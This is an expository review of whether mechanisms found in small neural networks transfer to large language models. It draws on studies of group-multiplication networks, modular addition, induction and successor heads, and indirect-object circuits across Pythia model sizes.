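If universality fails, Chughtai and colleagues write, researchers who study small or single models "may be wasting substantial effort" and should instead interpret the models of real interest directly or build tools that automate the work. Gould and colleagues write that if representations are common across models and tasks, research on small models and narrow tasks "may be the best way to gain insights into LLM capabilities", but that if they are not, methods that work on large models without lessons from small ones may be more fruitful. Both claims are conditional, and both groups report at least partial support for universality. The case for studying large models directly also requires reasons to think that mechanisms change.

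**Size.** A larger network has room for solutions that a small one cannot store. The hand-built network stores each function separately, but a larger one could store pairs of neighbouring functions as single items. The in-order task has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such pairs, not counting the identity function. With one hidden unit for each combination of digit and pair, storing them would take 640 units. That is more than the 480 units in one block of the 12-layer network, but only a ninth of the 5,760 in all twelve. The network could still compute unseen compositions of five functions by joining stored pairs, so we could not tell from its correct answers that it stored pairs. Storing pairs would help little in the step-by-step format, which requires every intermediate result, but in the direct format it would reduce five steps to three. Trained networks may pack information more tightly than one entry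 per unit, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what fits.

**Depth.** Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, need more than one layer. Someone who studied only one-layer models would never have found them, however many seeds they tried, so the family view's remedy of training more small networks does not help.

**Training data.** The one-layer and 12-layer networks of Ramesh and colleagues learned from the same kind of data, built from 20 lookup tables on digits, but commercial language models learn from very different data. An inference from the one-layer network to a language model therefore has to hold across a difference in data as well as size. Even if the universality hypothesis covers similar tasks as well as identical ones, it doesn't specify how similar they must be. A language model also has to share its parts among a huge number of tasks, whereas the small network can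 use all of its parts for one.

Another argument for the direct-study view is that toy tasks give researchers little practice in finding unknown mechanisms. Ramesh and colleagues could design a network by hand because they had written the task and knew how to solve it. People use large language models mostly for tasks that nobody can write a simple program for, so a researcher studying one may have no candidate mechanism to look for. This would be a problem even if universality were true, since a mechanism that occurs only in complicated tasks will not show up in a simple one.

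One can support working directly on large models without doubting universality. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah also discusses why he thinks it is necessary to work with the largest models. This is compatible with what he says about universality, since large networks may contain every mechanism found in small ones and many others. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems and let the team test its progress on today's models. Nanda is also an author of the study that defined strong and weak universality. The change concerns which work is productive, and one can agree with it while believing that many mechanisms recur. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* more mildly recommends that researchers "analyze problems that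 really matter" instead of only toy problems.

Direct study takes a lot of work, and its results may not apply to new models. Olah and colleagues imagine a world in which every species has cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might study only a few important species, and interpretability researchers in the same position would have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues also consider intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch. The family view and the direct-study view disagree mostly about how much transfers.

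### The laboratory view

Olah and colleagues write that the failure of universality would not be "completely fatal to circuits research". The laboratory view is the stronger claim that small networks have uses that don't depend on universality.

One view is that a small network can prove that a mechanism is possible. A one-layer network that composes functions in the step-by-step format shows that transformers don't need many layers to do so, whatever larger networks do. A trained network is stronger evidence than one built by hand. For example, Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with as many layers as there are functions can compose them in the direct format, without writing out intermediate results. But their 12-layer network did not learn to do this for unseen compositions of five lookup tables, even when the training data contained 2,000 of the 3,125 in-order compositions.

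Small networks can also supply hypotheses. Ramesh and colleagues say in their introduction that they want to develop "interpretable demonstrations and mechanistic hypotheses" in a controlled setting. This aim is more modest than their later appeal to the universality hypothesis, and much of their study would hold without that appeal. A specific hypothesis saves a lot of work in a large network. If the choice of function passes through a single attention layer, a researcher can find that layer in a 12-layer transformer with twelve activation patches, one per attention layer. Without this assumption, the researcher might have to consider all 4,095 possible sets of attention layers.

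A third use of small networks is to test interpretability methods. The post series *Which Circuit is it?* seeks "methodological clarity at the smallest scale" through experiments on toy models, some of them small enough for researchers to catalogue every subcircuit. A network with ten components has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of components, so researchers can test them all and see whether a method picked the right one, or whether several explain the behaviour equally well. The 144 attention heads of the 12-layer transformer have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Researchers can also check a method on hand-built networks, for which they know the correct explanation in advance. If a method gives the wrong answer for a network like the one in Theorem C.1, there is little reason to trust it on a network that nobody understands.

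Only the first of these uses is completely independent of universality. A hypothesis from a small network is better than a guess only if small and large networks have something in common. Testing methods on small networks assumes that the methods behave similarly on large ones. A method that passes every test on a network with ten components may still fail on one with thousands, for instance because several components do the same job, so removing any one of them has no effect. These assumptions about transfer are weaker than strong universality, and a few failures undermine them less.

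### Where the views disagree

The views can be compared only on cases where researchers have examined the mechanisms of both the small and the large network. In each such case, universality is no longer needed to infer the large network's mechanism, which is already known. Together, however, these cases build a track record that can justify inferences about networks nobody has examined. The views differ on five questions. The table omits the laboratory view, which makes no prediction about any of them.

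| Question | Transfer view | Family view | Direct-study view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do networks with different random seeds learn the same algorithm? | Yes, down to the circuits | The same principles, but different circuits | Perhaps, but this would not settle what larger networks do |
| Does a mechanism survive when the network grows? | Yes | The principle does | Not reliably |
| Does greater depth change the algorithm? | No | It changes the circuits but not the principle | It can, by making new algorithms possible |
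| Do small transformers in different studies compose in the same way? | Yes, if their tasks are similar | They use variants of one approach | It depends on the task and the data |
| Do pretrained language models compose as small transformers do? | Yes | They use a recognizable variant | Small transformers cannot settle this |

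## Whether networks trained on one task learn one algorithm

To tell whether two networks learned the same algorithm, researchers must first work out what each one does. This is easiest on tasks for which mathematicians already know the possible solutions. Chughtai and colleagues therefore tested strong and weak universality on networks that multiply two elements of a finite group.

### Multiplication with matrices

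A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule is associative, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, S5, in which ab means "first b, then a". The network receives a and b as arbitrary labels and has to output ab. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the 120² = 14,400 pairs in S5 and tested on the rest.

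A representation of a group assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For addition modulo 5, ρ(k) can be a rotation of the plane by k × 72°. A turn of 216° followed by one of 288° has the same effect as a turn of 144°, just as 3 + 4 = 2. Rotating by k × 144° also works, so this group has representations with frequencies 1 and 2. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't break down into smaller representations. Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations.

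The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity matrix, and no matrix in a representation has a larger trace. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, so for addition modulo 5 with frequency 1 the score is 2cos(72° × (a + b − c)). The table gives the scores for a = 3 and b = 4.

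| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The right answer, 2, wins in every row. A network could use either frequency or both, and its answers would not reveal which.

### What the group networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network without attention, trained on S5. It looked up a vector for a and another for b, passed both through a hidden layer of 128 units and produced a logit for each of the 120 permutations. If the network used the algorithm, its logits should be a weighted sum of traces. The traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance. One was the sign representation, which is +1 for permutations made of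 an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The other was the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices.

The weights also fitted the algorithm. Each embedding table could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, the number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for the sign. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign, and 2 were never active.

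Ablations showed that the network relied on these parts. Its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was about 0.000002 before ablation. Removing the hidden activity that encodes ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that results from giving all 120 answers the same probability. Removing the corresponding activity for the sign raised the loss only to 0.0009. The activity that encodes ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounts for 77% of the variance in the standard units, and ρ(ab) accounts for only 11%. Yet removing the activity for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference, so the amount of activity was a misleading measure of importance.

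The researchers then trained this architecture and a one-layer transformer on each of seven groups from four seeds, for a total of 56 networks. The groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6 and the even permutations in S5. In all seven, a few representations explained over 93% of the variance in the embeddings and unembeddings on average, and removing ρ(ab) ruined performance. Keeping only ρ(ab) usually preserved performance, but it worked less well for addition. In the transformers that added modulo 118, it raised the average loss from 0.0000002 to 0.255, so the algorithm left out something those networks used.

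Apart from this gap, the same algorithm described every network, which supports weak universality. Strong universality did not hold across 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, varying only the random seed. Most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and standard representations, but others learned more. Three other representations appeared less often, and a sixth never appeared. Analyzing only the first network would have revealed two of the five representations that the networks learned. The transformers also consistently learned fewer representations than the networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

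### Two explanations of the same network

Chughtai and colleagues showed that the hidden units turn ρ(a) and ρ(b) into ρ(ab), but they showed how only for one-dimensional representations. A hidden unit only adds two inputs and applies ReLU, which isn't an obvious way to multiply matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for S5 and S6 and found a different algorithm, which uses cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose a hidden unit tests whether ab belongs to this set. The permutation b acts first and moves the object from place 5 to some place i, so ab belongs to the set only if a then moves the object from place i to place 1.

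Let i be the place to which b moves the object from place 5, and let j be the place whose object a moves to place 1. The unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from b for i = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a for j = 1 to 5. The two inputs cancel exactly when i = j, so a nonzero sum means that ab is not in the set. ReLU removes negative sums, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect them. One of the two units is then active whenever ab does not move the object from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting place and destination, and together they identify every permutation in S5.

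This account contains no matrices, yet it describes the same architecture on the same task, and causal tests supported both explanations. If researchers can't agree on the algorithm of one network, they will find it hard to tell whether a second network shares it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both explanations correctly describe individual hidden units but not how the units work together. Their explanation is easiest to picture for the permutations of four objects. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which rearranges its corners. The representation gives the matrix of that rotation or reflection, and the cosets show which corner goes where. For S5, the corners are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

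The smallest network of this type has 25 hidden units for the standard representation, one for each ordered pair of corners (u, v). It gives candidate c the score

score(c) = −Σ (u · gv) ReLU[w · (u − v)], with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

The sum runs over all pairs, gv is the corner to which g moves v, and w is a fixed direction. For corners at distance 1 from the centre, u · gv is 1 if g moves v to u and −1/4 if it doesn't. The score can therefore be rewritten as

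score(c) = S/4 − (5/4) Σ ReLU[w · (gv − v)],

where the sum now runs over the five corners v, and S is the same for every candidate. If c = ab, then g is the identity, no corner moves and nothing is subtracted. For any other c, at least one corner moves forward along w, as long as w distinguishes the corners, and the score is lower. The network never needs to compute the product of two matrices explicitly.

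This also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than the one made by multiplying its matrices by the sign of each permutation, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two have the same dimension. The smallest set of points that the standard representation rearranges has 5 members and needs 25 hidden units, while the smallest set for the other representation has 10 members and needs 100. Across all the representations of S5, networks learned those with smaller sets more often. Which representation a given seed leads to may be a matter of chance, but the odds depend on how many units each one needs.

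To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and wrote a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without testing every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks, and a program based on cosets proved nothing for any of them. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's bound may be too loose. But many of the networks where it failed did deviate from the explanation. Some lacked certain pairs of corners, and in others w varied between units. The networks with a varying w also had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them with a worse solution.

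All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier studies described, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal tests on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. The same problem could arise if ablations and patches were tried on Ramesh and colleagues' 12-layer transformer. Such tests could refute a proposed mechanism, but if it passed them, a different mechanism might pass as well.

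### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also use the same representation in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Many placed the numbers on circles, as the rotations above do, but then followed one of two procedures.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, this requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and finds which pair of opposite slices it falls into. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

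The two procedures usually give the same answer but different scores. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle, so the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|, where θ is the angle between 0 and 1 on the circle. Modulo 5, with θ = 72°, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 equal 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 2 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 1.62 for 3 + 4, but only 0.62 for 0 + 2. If two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is at the centre and contains no information about the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

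Zhong and colleagues could choose which algorithm a network learned by changing its attention layer. A standard transformer learned the Clock, while one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value learned the Pizza. When they isolated a single circle in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes, and the algorithm the networks tended to learn switched sharply at a certain strength. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

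Most of their one-layer transformers fitted neither description. Only 34% had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms to future work. Their criterion for a circle was strict. Each of the four main directions in the embeddings had to follow a single wave almost perfectly, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would have failed. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the claim that all networks use group representations. Chughtai and colleagues based this claim on 16 modular addition networks with nearly the same settings, whereas Zhong and colleagues varied the settings widely.

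### One description for all of them

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both convert numbers into rotations, combine the rotations, and give the highest score to the candidate that undoes the combined rotation. However, they combine the rotations differently.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both Clock and Pizza networks. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. In networks, the remainders are only approximate. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, one group of hidden units has frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a unit in this group that is strongly active for some number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above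 and 4 below it. The group thus narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other frequencies narrow it down further. A Clock network has the same pattern.

A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each. The approximate remainder theorem does not predict that 0 + 2 will be harder than 3 + 4 for one network but just as easy for another. Predicting this requires knowing which network uses the Pizza algorithm. The abstract description is enough for the family view, but predicting errors or modifying a particular network also requires the details.

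In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what networks share without first proposing an algorithm. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task. Keeping only the core preserves performance, and removing it reduces performance to about chance. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence with four possible states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core, and although the cores were almost perpendicular to one another, a linear map could convert one into another nearly perfectly.

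This agreement is less surprising than it seems. A network that solves the task has to distinguish four states, and four points with their average subtracted span at most three dimensions. A linear map can convert any such set of four points into any other, as long as neither set lies in a plane, so the cores had to match to the extent that they record only the current state.

The second experiment is more informative, because the task has several solutions. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. All three developed rotations, but with different frequencies, which agrees with the results of Chughtai and colleagues. With longer training, the networks kept adding frequencies until they had nearly all 26 possible ones. Schiffman attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The example modulo 5 shows why, since with both frequencies the right answer scores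 4 and the others −1, a lead of 5. With frequency 1 alone, the lead is only 1.38, so the network would have to make that frequency 3.6 times as strong to get the same lead. If the penalty is the sum of the squared strengths, it is 1 + 1 = 2 with both frequencies and 13.1 with one.

Differences between seeds might therefore disappear with enough training, since networks that use every frequency can't differ in which ones they use. But this probably doesn't happen on every task. Chughtai and colleagues also used weight decay and trained for 250,000 epochs, and most of their S5 networks still ended up with two representations. Zhong and colleagues even suspect that weight decay made some of the circles in their networks unimportant.

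Schiffman also found cores in six pretrained language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, and reversing it reversed the preference. The models therefore represent grammatical number in a similar way at that point, but this does not show that they determine the subject's number by the same steps.

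### Language models trained from different seeds

There is no list of known solutions for language modeling, so researchers compare the parts of language models directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons activated on the same inputs as counterparts in the other models.

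The figure may be this low because the models compute the same things in different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on the residual streams of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different seeds. He used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. At most layers, an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant would. After he rotated the second model's activations to line up with the first's, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

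However, good reconstruction does not prove that the features are the same. In a control on a much smaller transformer, McCann gave an autoencoder random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. The autoencoder still explained 94 to 98% of the variance, almost as much as after the rotation. A better test is whether the same features are active on the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models rose from below 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5, which leaves many without a close match.

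Rotation can't explain the low figure for neurons. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate doesn't change the input to any MLP neuron, so each neuron is still active on the same text. If the five GPT-2 models differed only by a rotation, nearly all of their neurons would match.

The group networks suggest a better explanation. Wu and colleagues' formula works with almost any direction w, and the activity of every hidden unit depends on w. Two networks can therefore use the same formula with different w, and their units will be active to different degrees on the same pairs. The early layers of Li and colleagues' image classifiers also seemed to divide similar features differently among their units. A low rate of matching neurons is therefore compatible with a shared algorithm, but it isn't evidence for one.

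### From pairs to chains

The group networks generalize to pairs of elements absent from their training data. This is a simple form of compositional generalization, but it doesn't involve chains of functions. A group network combines two elements in one forward pass, and its training doesn't require the result to be usable as input for another step.

The two tasks are mathematically related, because the lookup tables of Ramesh and colleagues are permutations of ten digits, and combining two of them is also multiplication in a group, with 10! elements. But in the step-by-step format, their transformer applies one table at a time and doesn't need to compute the permutation that two tables make together. The experiments on groups and modular addition therefore give little evidence about how often networks would find the right table by its position and how often by its group.

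To test whether networks learn one algorithm for function composition, researchers could train 59 one-layer transformers on the same 50 compositions, varying only the seed. They would work out the mechanism in one network and use it to write down predictions for cases where rival mechanisms would behave differently, such as when a function from the second group is in third place. They would then check the predicted attention patterns and output digits in the other 58. If all 59 networks behaved the same way, the researchers could be 95% confident that any variant occurs in fewer than 5% of networks. If they found variants, they could train the networks for much longer to see whether the differences persist.

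## Whether a mechanism survives when the network grows

The networks in the last section differed in their random seeds but hardly in their size. To apply a one-layer explanation to a 12-layer transformer, Ramesh and colleagues also have to assume that the mechanism stays the same as the network grows. Researchers test this by fixing the task and looking for the same components in models of several sizes. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper than smaller ones, so most of these tests measure the combined effect of width and depth.

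### Induction heads and successor heads

Induction heads have been studied the longest. Elhage and colleagues found them in small attention-only models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022) then looked for them in transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They asked whether these heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, in-context learning got much worse. In the largest models, they only observed that heads with the same copying behaviour exist and form in the same short period of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves. They described their evidence as causal for small attention-only models and correlational for larger models with MLP layers.

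Timing is weak evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, because anything else that forms in the same period would fit equally well. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers still debate how directly induction heads are involved. It is fairly certain that large models contain these heads, but less certain that the heads contribute as much to in-context learning as they do in small models.

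Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families. They score each head directly from the model's weights. They take the vector for "Monday" and pass it through the first MLP layer, then the matrices that determine what the head copies, and finally the unembedding. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. They count it as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters.

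This score takes little enough compute to calculate for every head in a large model, but it leaves out all the layers between the first MLP layer and the head, and it doesn't depend on where the head attends. A head that would turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" can't do so if it never attends to "Monday".

Gould and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in one head of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They found ten features in the head's input, one for each final digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", but also for "February" and "second". They trained a simple classifier to read the final digit from the vectors for numbers, and it was correct for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, such as the months. They could also change the head's output by adding and subtracting these features. They report similar number representations in other models, but they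 ran the detailed tests on only one model size.

### One task at five sizes

The best evidence that a whole algorithm survives growth comes from Pythia, a family of language models that share their training data, with copies saved at many points during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines four tasks in these models: choosing the right pronoun for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, completing a year so that a war ends after it begins, and identifying an indirect object. In the last task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary".

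The researchers searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit had to retain at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a different input, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver. They tracked the algorithm itself only on the indirect-object task, starting at 160 million parameters because the smallest model never learned that task.

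Other researchers had already worked out an algorithm for this task in GPT-2 small. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

In Pythia, copy suppression heads also contribute to the last step by lowering the score of the repeated name.

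To measure how much each step matters, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect along one route and leaves its other effects alone. They divided the effect of removing the expected heads by the effect of removing every component that could influence the same step. Suppose removing everything upstream of the name-mover heads lowers Mary's lead over John by 2.0 logits, and removing only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads would then score 60%. Scores in the five models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters were generally above 50%, and the heads in the last step scored above 70%. Once the circuit had formed, scores stayed in these ranges for the rest of training.

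The individual heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head lost that function just as another head took it over. The model's performance stayed the same. If a function can move between heads within one model, finding it in a different head of a larger model isn't evidence that the larger model uses a different algorithm.

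Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 on the pronoun task to 0.9 on the year task. In the smallest model that learned the indirect-object task, the circuit had no duplicate-token heads, although the other models' circuits did. An explanation based on this model alone would have been mostly right about a model more than 17 times its size, but it would have missed these heads.

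These results support the family view better than the transfer view, at least if transfer means identical circuits. They also leave some room for a different mechanism. Tigges and colleagues looked for the types of heads already known from GPT-2 small, and counted a head only if it behaved like its type and removing it reduced performance. With a score just above 50%, components outside the known algorithm could account for nearly half of the effect. The researchers also warn that they studied one family of models and simple tasks, and that tasks too hard for small models may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

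The models also learned at similar points in training. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size, and increasing the size beyond a certain point did not speed up learning. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to identify indirect objects about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks first, and the same tasks were common for all these models because they had the same training data. This would explain why size has so little effect on timing, and it is also a reason to compare only models trained on the same data.

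### Five ways for a mechanism to match

Whether a mechanism survives depends on what has to stay the same. Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond. The right-hand column applies them to the attention head that fetches the next function's name in a network that composes functions.

| Respect | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both networks have a head that fetches the name |
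| Developmental | When it forms in training | The head forms after the same number of training sequences |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The head is halfway through both networks |
| Relational | How it works with other components | Its output goes to an MLP layer that applies the function |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | Both networks represent names and digits in orthogonal directions |

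Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and treats the others as additional evidence. A claim about mechanism usually also needs the relational match, because two heads might fetch the same name for different purposes. The embeddings Ramesh and colleagues compared in their one-layer and deeper networks have only a configurational match.

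Trott tested the developmental and positional respects on heads that attend to the previous token. These are the earlier heads on which induction heads depend. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each, at 16 points in training. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For each head h, he calculated

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1),

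where the sum runs from the second token of a sentence to the last, n is the number of tokens, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

At every size and for every seed, the strongest of these heads formed around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The heads' position varied more than their timing. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, some seeds developed the head in layer 3 and others in layer 4.

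The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because two scores that start near zero, rise once at about the same time and then stay high will correlate strongly whatever the heads do with the information. Trott also measured only attention patterns and didn't intervene on the heads, so the results don't show that the heads affect predictions, or that they do so in the same way at each size.

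Among models of different sizes, two large ones resembled each other more than two small ones did. If this also holds for other mechanisms, findings from a medium-sized model will transfer to a large one more reliably than findings from a tiny model will.

### Models of similar size but different training

Pythia models of different sizes share their training data and general design, but a small research model and a commercial one usually do not. Two studies from 2026 compare models of similar size from different developers, and their results indicate how much differences in data and design matter.

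*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total, but each layer sends a token through only 8 of its 64 small MLPs, called experts. For each task, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on the indirect-object task, in percentage points.

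| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Name-mover heads removed | S-inhibition heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different type of head. Removing the same previous-token heads from Pythia left its accuracy at completing years unchanged, so the earlier result isn't just the effect of breaking the model. Removing S-inhibition heads from OLMoE reduced the right name's average lead from 3.95 to 0.95 logits but hardly affected the model's accuracy, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the effect of these heads.

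Xu also tested the models on completing years, continuing sequences such as days and months, and recalling the city where one of two people lives after reading where both live. He emphasizes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model matched in both the main type of head and the approximate size of its effect. This criterion exaggerates the differences, since two models can use the same heads to different degrees. On the city task, for instance, both OLMo and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points. Each model also had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed instead of the data or architecture. The experiment shows that a model's size and task are not enough to predict which heads matter most, but it can't show that mechanisms change with size, because the models are similar in size.

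Xu's result for name-mover heads seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that the last step of the algorithm mattered at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a range that includes Pythia 1B. But the two experiments measured different things:

- **Selection:** Xu chose heads by where they attend. Tigges and colleagues also required that removing a head reduce performance, which excludes heads like the ones Xu found.
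- **Grouping:** Tigges and colleagues combined name-mover heads with copy suppression heads, while Xu tested name-mover heads without them.
- **Intervention:** Xu removed a head's whole output, so later layers could respond to the change. Path patching isolates one route.
- **Measure:** Xu's +7 refers to accuracy, while Tigges and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the two names.

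Xu's own data suggest that the name-mover heads have some effect. When he removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points, 20 more than when he removed only the S-inhibition heads, and the model began to score the wrong name above the right one. He infers that Pythia has an early route to the answer and a partly redundant late one. Both studies could be right, but each on its own gives a quite different picture of Pythia 1B. Xu's set-up also needs checking, because GPT-2 small, the model in which this circuit was first described, got only 13% of his prompts right.

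In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. He looked for neurons that respond to a grammatical construct, such as a loop, and not just to its keyword. For each construct in Python and Rust, he wrote 50 prompts that use it and 50 that contain the keyword in another role, such as "for" in a comment. If 100 neurons are active on all the loop prompts, and 91 of them are also active on all the comment prompts, the remaining 9% are specific to the construct.

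Largely the same constructs had many specific neurons in Qwen and DeepSeek. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.64 for 58 Python constructs and 0.67 for 57 Rust constructs. However, the specific neurons were most prominent at different relative depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The circuits also developed differently from layer to layer. For some keywords, such as "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits were large by layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. Wilam concludes that what models represent is universal, but that where and how they process it varies between models.

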